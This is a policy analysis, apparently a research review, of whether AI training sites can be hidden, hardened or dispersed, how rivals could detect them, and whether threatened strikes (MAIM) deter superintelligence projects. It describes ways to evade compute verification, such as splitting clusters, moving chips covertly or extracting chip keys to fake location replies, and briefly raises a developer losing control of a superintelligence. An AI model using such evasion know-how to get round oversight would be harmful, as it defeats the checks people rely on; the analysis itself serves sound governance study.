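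An underwater data centre is a set of sealed capsules connected to the shore by a cable for power and data. Seawater carries the heat away. Some designs fill the capsule with dry nitrogen. Others submerge the servers in a non-conductive fluid, which lets the capsule match the pressure of the water outside.

Existing underwater data centers are tiny by the standards of AI training. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a 240-kilowatt capsule on the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. The Chinese company Highlander has run commercial modules of about 400 servers off Hainan since 2023. Its newer site near Shanghai, which is only partly submerged, was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026 and should eventually reach 24. Several other figures in the study come from companies' own announcements.

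Teague and colleagues estimate that 100,000 H100s and their supporting equipment would need about 150 megawatts, a little more than the MIRI figure, and that denser chips could raise this to 200. Housing the cluster underwater would take 75 to 100 capsules of 2 megawatts each, and nobody has verifiably operated a fully submerged capsule of that size. With capsules the size of Natick's, the cluster would need more than 600.

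Power and cooling are easier to provide than the internal network. Undersea cables already carry a gigawatt or more, and an early Natick test used only 3 per cent of its power for cooling. But a cluster this large needs hundreds of switches, and the cables between them work only over short distances. Copper reaches about 3 metres and the cheaper optical kind about 50, so engineers would have to pack the equipment tightly and lay it out precisely.

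Maintenance is the biggest obstacle to training in a sealed capsule. Technicians in large clusters constantly reseat optical connectors, clean fibres and swap failed parts, which nobody can do inside the capsule. Meta's Llama 3 run had 419 unexpected interruptions, or about one every three hours on 16,384 chips. At that rate, 100,000 chips would have one every half hour. Many faults need only a restart, and Natick's servers failed at an eighth of the usual rate, perhaps because they were kept in nitrogen and nobody was there to bump them. But Natick ran no AI chips, and nitrogen does not prevent optical faults, which may be the most serious kind.

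A state could install spare chips and duplicate links so that the cluster could work around failures, but Teague and colleagues think this would still cause severe delays. Upgrades would also be slow, since new chips come out every 12 to 18 months and the capsules are meant to stay underwater for three to five years. The company Subsea Cloud says it can recover a capsule in 4 to 16 hours, but no one has shown this at scale.

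The study does not estimate the total price. It suggests that the work at sea would probably be the largest cost beyond that of an ordinary site, since only about 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay power cables. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which need similar pressure vessels.

Water would protect the capsules from drones, but they would be vulnerable to sabotage, and an attacker could stop the chips just by cutting a cable. The explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines in 2022 showed how easily someone can attack equipment on the seabed and how hard it is to prove who did it.

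Teague and colleagues consider underground sites and ordinary buildings much easier options, mainly because technicians can walk in to make repairs. Their reasoning is convincing for current training methods, in which every chip waits for the others. It would be less convincing if developers adopted methods that tolerate failures, some of which Google is already testing.

### Training across several sites

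Engineers usually split a training run across sites by giving each one a copy of the model and a share of the data. Sites that combine their model updates after every step need far more bandwidth than ordinary long-distance links provide. Developers can either install much faster links or make the sites communicate less.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works through the first remedy for an imaginary run that uses 10 gigawatts at 23 sites in the eastern United States. The model has 72 trillion weights, and the run takes about 100 days. To finish on time, the sites must complete a step about every 4.8 seconds. Epoch AI allows 5 per cent of that, or about a quarter of a second, for communication:

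- A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel through the 4,800 kilometres of fibre that join the sites.
- Sending the corrections takes about another 190 milliseconds on links of six petabits per second, which is 60,000 times the capacity of a 100-gigabit link.

The run would take at most five days longer than on a single site. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the price of building the data centres.

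Companies have only tried splitting training between sites on a smaller scale. Epoch AI reports that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and that Nvidia trained a model with 340 billion weights in two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft's network between its AI sites carries up to 400 terabits per second, according to a company executive quoted in the online notes *multicluster training*. That is a fifteenth of what Epoch AI's example requires on each link. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power there, because long links add faults, permits and engineering work.

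Spreading a training run across sites makes it more resilient to attack. In the example, destroying an average site would remove about 4 per cent of the chips, although the other sites would have to pause while engineers reorganised the run. But the network would be no harder to find than a single campus, because every site would be a large data centre drawing 300 to 800 megawatts and connected to its neighbours by a private cable.

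For the second remedy, the sites train separately for many steps before comparing results. The best-known method, DiLoCo, comes from Google researchers. In its simplest form:

new shared weights = old shared weights + s × average of (each site's weights − old shared weights)

Here s controls how far the shared model moves at each exchange. If the sites exchange results every 500 steps instead of after every step, they need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth. Each operation improves the model a little less, because the sites' copies drift apart between exchanges.

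This loss grows with the number of sites. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that going from one site to eight has the same effect as dividing the compute by 1.5. Extending the pattern gives a rule for N sites:

loss factor = 1.5^(log₂ N / 3)

The factor is 1.7 for 16 sites and 6 for 10,000. The larger figure is a long extrapolation from small experiments, and newer methods may do better.

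Google DeepMind's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a way to train a model on separate groups of chips that do not wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready, gives more weight to those that have processed more data, and sends back the combined result. If a group fails, the others continue training and it catches up later.

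The Google team simulated ordinary hardware faults, assuming that each chip fails once a year. A single synchronised cluster of 2.4 million chips did useful work only 40 per cent of the time, even though it could drop broken machines and continue. When the chips were split into 16 independent groups, the figure rose to 86 per cent. The resulting models performed about as well as normally trained ones. However, the failures were simulated, and the team used only thousands of real chips.

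Google designed the method to tolerate breakdowns, but it would also help after a strike. If each group occupied its own site, losing one of 16 sites would remove about 6 per cent of the compute and the run would continue. The central program would need a backup somewhere else.

Such methods can work over fairly ordinary connections. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The training used 236 times less bandwidth than synchronised training, with no loss of quality on standard tests. Leading models are far larger, so the result suggests, but does not establish, that developers could train them this way.

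Training on thousands of small machines over the public internet is much further behind. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest such runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of leading models. Their compute was growing twentyfold a year, compared with fivefold for leading models, but Epoch AI doubted that these networks could gather enough chips to catch up this decade.

Distributing training secretly would be harder still. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) argues that a covert network would need tens of thousands of small installations, with technicians visiting each one, and that someone would almost certainly talk. MIRI has a reason to favor this conclusion, since it wants a treaty that such networks could undermine, but involving so many people would make the network hard to keep secret. Spreading chips this thinly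 would make a strike almost useless, but it would also make the project much weaker.

### Moving abroad or renting from others

Developers can train a model far from its users, Brookings notes, although the systems that answer users' questions need to be nearby to respond quickly. Countries with spare power and money, especially the Gulf states, have therefore been able to compete for training sites, while American developers face slow grid connections and local opposition at home.

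A foreign site puts the developer under another government's laws. Brookings warns that the host may demand access to data, that foreign spies may steal the weights, and that the host gains leverage that would be hard to escape. No agreement with the host can guarantee that the site will survive a war.

A foreign site may not deter an attack, even though the attacker would have to strike a third country and perhaps bring it into the conflict. Iran attacked data centres in the UAE and Bahrain because they belonged to an American company and their hosts worked with the United States. EnterpriseAM reports that in October 2026 the speaker of Iran's parliament threatened any government in the region that gave money, land or energy to AI companies that Iran considers complicit in attacks on it. An ally with weaker air defences and a hostile neighbour may be a worse location than the developer's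 own country.

Renting cloud capacity is the fastest way to replace a lost cluster, if enough is available. A developer can rent a few thousand chips fairly easily, but a cluster for a leading model may require capacity that another company had planned to use. The owner can also end the contract if its government objects. Chinese developers are especially exposed to this risk because many of the advanced chips outside China belong to American companies or are subject to American export rules. Vogt and Kollars note that American and Chinese firms are both investing heavily in Johor, Malaysia, where Beijing might press the authorities to shut out American companies during a crisis. Washington could also press them to shut out Chinese companies.

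Renting computing capacity gives only limited secrecy. A rival may not know what a particular customer is running, but the provider and usually the host government know who the customer is.

### What owners have done since the Gulf strikes

The clearest response so far is in Abu Dhabi. Six people told Reuters in September 2026 that the UAE was revising its plan for a five-gigawatt AI campus. It would probably build a network of data centres around the country instead of one site of 26 square kilometres. Officials were considering putting some underground and the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. They also planned interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and extra power and cooling.

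The plan is not final, and Reuters could not establish what it would cost or how long it would delay the project. The first phase, a $30 billion one-gigawatt cluster, is going ahead at the original site with some added protection. G42, the Emirati company in charge, said work was progressing as planned. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have announced they will harden their sites, but have not given details.

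Some business has also moved. The UAE normally requires certain organisations to store their data in the country, but it has allowed them to store it abroad while Amazon repairs its facilities. Egypt is trying to win customers from the Gulf, and two companies there have committed $400 million to data centres. But Amazon and Microsoft still plan to open new sites in Saudi Arabia.

Owners have hardened and dispersed their sites, and a few customers have left. No public evidence shows that anyone has hidden a training site because of the strikes, though successful concealment would leave none. Owners in the Gulf also have good reason to stay visible because they need foreign investors, American chip suppliers and paying customers, all of whom want to know where the machines are. Keeping a location quiet did not help much either. In April, Iran published a video with a map of the Abu Dhabi project,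 whose location was not publicly known at the time. Two people familiar with the project later confirmed that the map was accurate.

An attack meant to stop a country from building superintelligence would give its government a much stronger reason for secrecy than these strikes did. Iraq, which began a covert weapons programme after losing its reactor, is a closer comparison, but its programme did not depend on foreign investors or paying customers.

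### Whether a hidden project could still reach the frontier

A company would find it hard to train models in secret. Developers raise money by advertising how much compute they will have and pay for it by selling access to their models, and they could do neither with a secret site. The plausible candidates for secret training are governments that can pay for the chips themselves and obtain them without a foreign supplier's consent. The United States could do this easily and China with more difficulty. Most other countries would need a foreign supplier, which would know about the chips before they arrived.

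A hidden site with 100,000 H100 chips could match the training run of Grok 4, one of the largest of 2025, in under seven months. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 30 per cent of that speed, the site would complete about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. Training methods 3.5 times as efficient would cut the time to about two months.

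The leaders have advanced since then, and better algorithms would not help the hidden project catch up, because the leaders use them too. Suppose the hidden site starts with a tenth of a leader's compute and a fixed power supply. Installing the latest chips increases its compute 1.6-fold a year, while the leader's grows 2.6-fold, and algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year for both. The hidden project would start about a year behind and fall roughly another two and a half months behind every year. The real gap would probably be wider, because this estimate assumes that the project learns every new method immediately and keeps receiving new chips in secret.

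If strikes or a treaty stop the visible projects, the hidden project only has to reach a fixed level of capability. Starting with a tenth of the compute it needs, it would get there in about 16 months if chips and algorithms kept improving at the same rates. But with the visible laboratories closed, it would have fewer discoveries to copy. If algorithms improved at a third of the usual speed, it would need a little under three years.

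An attacker that only wants to win a race, as in Stokes's scenario, might accept driving a rival into hiding, since the rival would then have fewer chips. But Yudkowsky's moratorium would have to last much longer than three years, and every strike that enforced it would leave any hidden project with less competition.

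## How well hidden training sites can be found

To strike a hidden training site, a rival must first pick out one building among many and establish that it holds AI chips, not a bank's servers or a cryptocurrency mine. No hidden training site is publicly known, so published estimates of the chance of finding one are based on studies of openly built data centres and on reasoning about what would change if an owner tried to conceal such a site.

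*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of an AI treaty into three tasks: stopping known facilities from breaking the rules, making sure that newly made chips go only to known facilities, and finding capacity that is already hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten think the first two tasks will stay feasible even if dangerous training comes to need fewer chips, but that finding hidden capacity will eventually become impossible. Two of the eight treaty proposals they compare contain no measures for finding hidden capacity.

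*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification, each designed to catch violations on its own: security features built into chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The first three require access to the chips or control over how companies make them. Whistleblower programmes and interviews work best if the host government lets inspectors meet employees regularly. A state that has no agreement with its rival has to rely mainly on national intelligence.

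| Source | What it can show | What it misses | Does it need the target's cooperation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and supply-chain records | How many chips exist and who bought them | Where the chips are running, resale, smuggling | Not for foreign suppliers; yes for domestic ones |
| Satellite and infrared images | Construction, cooling and power equipment, heat | The chips, and most small sites | No |
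| Electricity data | Large, steady loads | What the load is for, and power generated on site | Usually |
| Intercepted communications | Orders, plans, contacts between staff | Training traffic inside the site | No |
| Human sources | Location and purpose | Projects with few, loyal staff | Not for spies; largely for interviews |
| Inspection | Whether a building contains AI chips | Buildings nobody suspects | Yes |

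### Following the chips

Sales records and company filings can show who owns AI chips even if nobody has seen the buildings that house them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (78 per cent) to the companies that own them. It identified the buildings for only 15 per cent of the chips, although it was looking only for very large sites.

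Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China. The other 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work would trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit isn't very reassuring, because a million chips would fill ten sites of 100,000 each.

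The limit also assumes that a hidden site would use untraced chips. A government could instead take chips from a company whose purchases are well documented and move them somewhere its rivals don't know about. The purchase records would still be accurate, but they wouldn't show where the chips had gone.

Smuggling also makes chips harder to track. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, in a 2025 report for CNAS, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers leave few records, and the estimate is now two years out of date. The median would be enough for one site of 100,000 chips. But many smuggled chips probably go to ordinary companies that can't buy them legally, so they aren't necessarily in hidden training sites.

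Chips could in future help to prove their location. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a method in which a chip answers messages from servers at known places. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance. If a reply arrives within two milliseconds of the message being sent, the chip is at most 300 kilometres from the server. The method depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could give false answers. It would also need new chips, or an extra processor beside each old one, so it would do little to locate the millions of chips already sold.

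Tracking new chips is easier than finding hidden ones, because fewer than 20 factories produce them and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for leading chips is infeasible today. If inspectors could follow every new chip from the factory, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of an agreement.

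Those conditions don't hold between rivals. The United States can ask TSMC and Nvidia for records but can't send auditors into Chinese chip factories without Beijing's consent. As China makes more of its own chips, American sales records will cover a smaller share of the chips it has.

### Searching from above

Analysts can use satellite images to track construction well at sites they already know about. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the UAE, with its owner's announcements. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier shows that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steel was still only nearing completion in August.

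Images can also give a rough idea of a site's size. Epoch AI counted the cooling units at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and estimated its power at 200 to 500 megawatts; the published figure was 300. In April 2025, photographs from an aeroplane showed 35 gas turbines there, though the company had sought permits for 15. But in both cases analysts knew where to look and could check what they saw against public documents.

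Finding a site from scratch is much harder. The Federation of American Scientists warns that analysts may not recognise even a very large data centre unless they already know its location, because the buildings can look too generic. They are shaped like warehouses, and some Amazon designs have no clearly visible cooling equipment. Cloud cover can hide a site for weeks, and ordinary images do not show the chips. The best time to look is during construction, when the foundations may reveal how many rows of servers the owner plans to install. Analysts would not get this view if the owner put the servers in an existing factory hall.

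Cooling is the best clue to a finished site. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how it fades as the site shrinks:

- **10,000 H100-equivalents, about 10 megawatts.** The site needs cooling towers or large chillers but fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres. Only about 3 per cent of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so the combination looks odd.
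- **1,000 H100-equivalents, about 1 megawatt.** The chillers look like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
- **100 H100-equivalents, about 100 kilowatts.** Everything fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Their threshold of 10 megawatts comes from a single test, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer used a program to classify satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies have better images and more analysts, but none of the owners in this sort of test was trying to fool the program. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers could not rule out the existence of an actively concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although a site at the upper end would be difficult to hide.

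Infrared images may help, because the walls, chillers and substation of a working data centre could all look warm. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to pick out individual buildings. The Federation of American Scientists leaves this method to future research, so no published test shows how well it separates a data centre from a factory that also runs day and night.

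### Electricity, signals and sensors on the ground

Most businesses use less power at night, while a training site draws nearly the same amount at all hours. A power company could search its records for that steady demand. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim's 2023 survey, the source of the earlier figure of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts, gives a range of 335 to 1,325, with 70 per cent confidence. They think this estimate is probably too low, because they lacked data on many Chinese sites and on companies' private data centres. They estimate that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres exceed 0.1 megawatts.

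Someone searching electricity records for a hidden training site would have to check more than data centres, because smelters, paper mills, chemical works and chip factories also run continuously. Judging by those records alone, a large cryptocurrency mine could also be a training site. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of more than 10,000 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, and the largest reach 500.

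Searchers can narrow the list of possible sites by combining power records with images, since a building that looks ordinary may use far more electricity than an ordinary building would. They need the utility's help to get those records, though, and a hostile government would refuse it. A site with its own power station wouldn't appear in the records.

Intercepting a site's data traffic reveals little about the training itself, because the huge flows of data between chips stay inside the building and the traffic to the outside world is modest and irregular. Intelligence services would learn more by intercepting the emails and phone calls of builders, suppliers and managers, or by breaking into their computers. Their ability to do this is secret, so outside researchers can only guess how often it would succeed.

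Instruments can also detect vibration, noise and electromagnetic emissions from cooling equipment and computers. They have to be near the site, so they can be used to confirm a suspected site but not to search a whole country. They are most useful for underground sites hidden from cameras.

### What people know

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' technical papers and found 287 for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres.

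Human sources work better against big projects than small ones, because anyone who knows about a secret site might expose it through a leak, a careless remark or recruitment by a foreign service. If each person had a 1 in 500 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one would is 63 per cent with 500 people and about 10 per cent with 50. The 1 in 500 figure is invented, and the real one could be lower because a state would choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Human sources may also become less useful over time, because fewer people need to know about a project that automates more of its research.

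Intelligence services have exposed hidden facilities. American and allied agencies had watched Iran's Fordow plant for years before President Obama revealed it in September 2009. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national agencies rather than through its own work.

Inspectors can enter a building, open the racks and count the chips, which can settle questions the other sources leave open. But Baker and colleagues classify inspections for hidden clusters as a supplement, because someone first has to identify a suspect site. There are too many candidates to visit them all quickly. If ten teams each inspected one site a week, 1,000 sites would take almost two years.

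A government is also unlikely to let foreign inspectors into the data centres that run its military or intelligence networks, which are among the easiest places for it to put AI chips. If a government delayed an inspection for several weeks, it might also remove some of the servers, though it would struggle to disguise the power supply and cooling.

### Whether a frontier-scale site can be hidden

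Rahman (2026) states flatly in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that data centres at the scale of the leading developers cannot be hidden, because they use too much power and land. But Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, Rahman's colleagues at MIRI, argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors should track chips instead of searching for data centres, partly because a search might miss the data centres that matter.

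These writers are mostly discussing sites of different sizes. Scher and Thiergart expect a state to spread its chips over many clusters. One cluster of 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes and below the level at which Clymer's program worked. Twenty such clusters would have as many chips as a site of 100,000. Scher and Thiergart think a government would gladly pay 30 per cent more to split the work this way. Rahman also worries about small, scattered sites and recommends chip tracking and whistleblower programmes to find them.

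Their second argument is that searching for data centres would be too intrusive. More than 80 per cent of the power that data centres used in 2024 went to work unrelated to AI, so inspectors would mostly be searching machines that aren't used for AI. Their third argument is that chips are easy to track because few factories make them. Both are good reasons to design a treaty around chips, but they don't help a state whose rival hasn't signed one, because that state can't inspect the rival's factories or stockrooms.

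Rahman's claim is more doubtful for a single site of about 100,000 chips. He supports it with Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, but Epoch AI found those sites through public sources, then used permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm the details. The owners built the sites openly and often advertised them. The catalogue is therefore weak evidence that anyone could find a site built by a government that issues no permits and publishes nothing.

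A major intelligence service would probably find a gigawatt campus before long, since the campus would need as much power as a large city and take years to build. Its purpose might still be unclear, because a state could house AI chips in a known data centre and say that it handles tax records. Satellites cannot solve the problem of undeclared clusters inside known data centres, which Baker and colleagues treat separately from standalone hidden sites.

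Harack, Trager and colleagues explain in *Verification for International AI Governance* that satellite images and espionage can show in broad terms what a country has invested in computing and power, but other states cannot reliably learn in detail what the machines are computing. An attacker could know where a large AI data centre is and still not know whether it was training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions.

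### Combining several weak sources

No single source is reliable, so a searcher would use several. If they work independently, the chance that at least one finds a site is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × (1 − p₄)

Suppose, with invented figures, that chip records have a 40 per cent chance of revealing a hidden site within a year, human sources 30, satellite images 30 and intercepted communications 20. The chance that all four miss it is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 24 per cent, which leaves a 76 per cent chance of finding it. A strike might cut off the chip records and human sources, and the chance would then fall to 44 per cent.

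Sources of intelligence on a hidden site are probably not independent, because one decision by the target can defeat several of them at once. A government that puts its project under military control might use chips it already owns, restrict the staff to vetted officers and keep all messages off public networks, so the sources would tend to fail together. If the government is careless, success with one source would tend to bring success with others, since analysts can use a tip from an engineer to decide where to point a satellite.

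To see how much this matters, suppose half of all hidden sites are careless and half are careful. The four sources have chances of 70, 55, 55 and 35 per cent against a careless site, but only 10, 5, 5 and 5 per cent against a careful one. Each source's average is the same as before. The combined results are not:

| Case | Found within 1 year | Within 16 months | Within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
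| Four independent sources | 76% | 85% | 94% |
| Only the two weaker sources, independent | 44% | 54% | 69% |
| Four sources, half the sites careful | 59% | 64% | 70% |

The 16-month column matches the earlier estimate of how long a hidden project with a tenth of the necessary compute would need. In the last row, more than a third of hidden sites would still be undiscovered by then. The searcher finds almost all the careless sites in the first year and makes little progress afterwards, because the remaining sites are mainly careful ones. The careful sites are also likely to belong to the governments with the most serious projects.

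Baker and colleagues argue that a state that wants to cheat on a treaty will look for the part of the verification system where it is least likely to be caught, so the system is only about as good as its weakest part. If that part were chip records, adding a second satellite to a system that already has good images would do little.

### False alarms and the decision to strike

A search also produces false alarms, which are a serious problem when hidden sites are rare. Suppose analysts screen 1,000 buildings that use a lot of power, and five of them contain hidden training sites. Their method flags 90 per cent of the hidden sites, but also 5 per cent of the other buildings. On average, it flags 4.5 of the five hidden sites and about 50 of the 995 other buildings, so only about one in 12 flagged buildings contains a hidden site.

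These inputs are also invented, but even a good method could produce this result. For even half of the flagged buildings to be training sites, the analysts would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.45 per cent. Clymer's test doesn't show whether they could, because a perfect record at recognising large data centres doesn't show how often the program would mistake a factory for one, or an ordinary data centre for a training site.

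A second check helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If analysts apply another method with the same accuracy to the flagged buildings, about four real sites and 2.5 innocent buildings remain, so 62 per cent are real. A third independent check raises the share to 97 per cent. But each check also discards some real sites, and only 3.6 of the five remain after three. The improvement is smaller if the checks share a weakness. For example, a cryptocurrency mine uses steady power, gives off heat and has large fans on the roof, so analysts could mistake it for a training site in all three checks.

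The first screening would only give an attacker a reason to investigate. Striking every flagged building would mean bombing about 50 that aren't hidden training sites, probably including factories, hospitals and other companies' data centres. An attacker that picked one flagged building at random would be wrong 11 times out of 12. If it waited for better evidence, the project would continue in the meantime, and the best evidence comes from inspectors, whom the target can turn away.

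Twice in 1998, the United States had to decide what to do about a suspected weapons site. On 20 August it fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which officials had linked to nerve gas based on a soil sample. The plant made medicines, and the US government never published convincing proof that it had made anything else. The same month, the press reported that American intelligence suspected North Korea of building a secret nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. This time the United States negotiated for access, and in May 1999 its inspectors found empty tunnels.

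## Whether the threat of a strike restrains developers

A government that expects a rival to bomb its largest training site may hold its developers back from the work that most alarms the rival, or it may let them continue and start moving the work underground. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect MAIM to produce restraint, while their critics mostly expect secrecy, hardened sites or war. No state is known to have threatened an attack to stop a rival's training run, so both sides argue mainly from theory and analogy.

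### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could invent weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and might even find a way to disable its rivals' nuclear forces. Promises to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure those rivals. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from such a promise by the United States.

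The main worry in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", the paper's name for the feedback loop described earlier once AI systems do all AI research. A recursion could turn a lead of a few months into one that nobody can close. The developer would also be most likely to lose control of the result at that point, so even its country's allies would have reason to object.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that states also have the means to interfere. Training sites are expensive, exposed and hard to put underground because of their heat, security at most AI companies is lax, and a few suppliers make the best chips. Fixing all this would take time and money that a developer needs to stay competitive. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, Hendrycks and Schmidt therefore expect MAIM to become "the default regime", whether or not anyone adopts it as a doctrine.

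Their recommendations are meant to make this situation less dangerous. A state would escalate in steps, from espionage to physical attack and finally to hostilities beyond AI, so that its rival could back down at any point. Governments would say in advance which projects they would attack, build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people, and let rivals check what the sites were doing. They would also avoid hardening the sites, because a protected project looks like a bid for dominance.

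Despite the similar name, MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction because it threatens to wreck a project before it is finished rather than to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja think American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme are a better parallel. Five months after they wrote this, the United States and Israel bombed Iran again. Hendrycks and Khoja claim only that MAIM could hold for some years while states arranged something more stable.

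### Where the red line would be

MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, an essay whose author does not speak for the whole institute, sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. The rival must be unable to reach its goal without crossing a red line, and the threatening state must be able to monitor that line and explain it clearly. The rival must believe that the state can attack and that it would. The damage from an attack must outweigh the value of the goal, and the rival's leaders must respond to costs and benefits.

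MIRI considers the red line the biggest problem for MAIM. Hendrycks suggests drawing it at thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. That leaves very little time between permitted work, such as letting AI write software, and a decisive advantage. Developers could also approach the line in small steps, none of which would seem worth a war.

A line drawn earlier, at the abilities that make a recursion possible, would have to cover most advanced development, because a model trained to write better code also becomes better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, or how much they will improve it after the main training run, and a foreign government would have to judge all this from a distance.

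Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, which is enough time to disrupt it. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, without saying what counts as sufficient, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO territory. NATO has no exact rule for when it would shoot one down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO never would.

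Ambiguity works best against acts that the other side can easily do without. No country needs to cause a blackout in the United States, but AI research is profitable and continues every day. A developer facing a vague limit has to guess how far it can go, and competition pushes it to assume it can go further. The Russian case is closer to that of AI research, and there ambiguity limits the incursions without ending them.

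MIRI would move the red line much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor than research, and early strikes cause the longest delays. But a threat to start a war over a half-built data centre is hard to believe. The earlier line would also rule out much of the AI development that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to allow, although that suits MIRI, which wants a moratorium.

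### What rivals could observe

*Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, describes two ways a state could misjudge its rival. The United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. Or American spies might miss a powerful new model design, and the United States would fail to act in time.

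Counting chips and data centres gives little warning of a better algorithm. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Espionage could provide some of the missing warning, but spies who can monitor a project can often steal from it too, so the target has good reason to treat them as thieves. The target may also spread false information to appear further behind than it is.

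Transparency measures would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of attack would give states the leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular. A state can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, and it needs inspections to see it. It could demand inspections by threatening targets unrelated to dangerous AI, but that would be closer to ordinary blackmail and could start a wider war.

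Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence, not MAIM. They are right that governments would fear each other without a doctrine, but with one, frightened officials also have attack plans and a public commitment to use them. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats a warning from an earlier essay he wrote with two colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute. They feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side watches the other obsessively and could go to war over a misreading.

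### Retaliation between nuclear powers

Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks the advantages of nuclear deterrence, in which an attack is unmistakable, the victim usually knows who launched it, and enough of the victim's weapons survive to retaliate. They also argue that the fear of retaliation might deter the saboteur instead of the developer. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American domination later to risking nuclear war now.

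Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not need retaliation or proof of who carried out the sabotage, because a developer that expects its project to fail has less reason to begin. That may be true of the developer, but it does not reduce the attacker's fear of reprisal. Their example of useful ambiguity is the American threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons. If that threat deters attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on American data centres, and MAIM would then fail to restrain the country most likely to build superintelligence first.

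They also expect norms to change once governments understand what superintelligence could do, so that a state trying to build it alone looks like the aggressor and sabotage looks like self-defence. Wildeford and Delaney wrote that people saw missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". Since then, Iran has carried out what Balents (2026), in *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*, calls the first deliberate physical attack on private data centres in military history. Iran followed it with a target list of dozens of sites run by American companies.

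The Iranian attacks have weakened the taboo, but they provide little evidence about how nuclear powers would behave. Iran was already at war, it hit buildings in countries without nuclear weapons, and it was not trying to stop a training run.

Mazarr objects to the logic of MAIM. He argues that the Cold War did not turn into open war because each side could retaliate after a first strike, so neither could gain by striking first. Under MAIM, both sides would instead stand ready to strike first. He suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, though he admits that such promises would not be enough on their own.

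### Whether an attack could deny the prize

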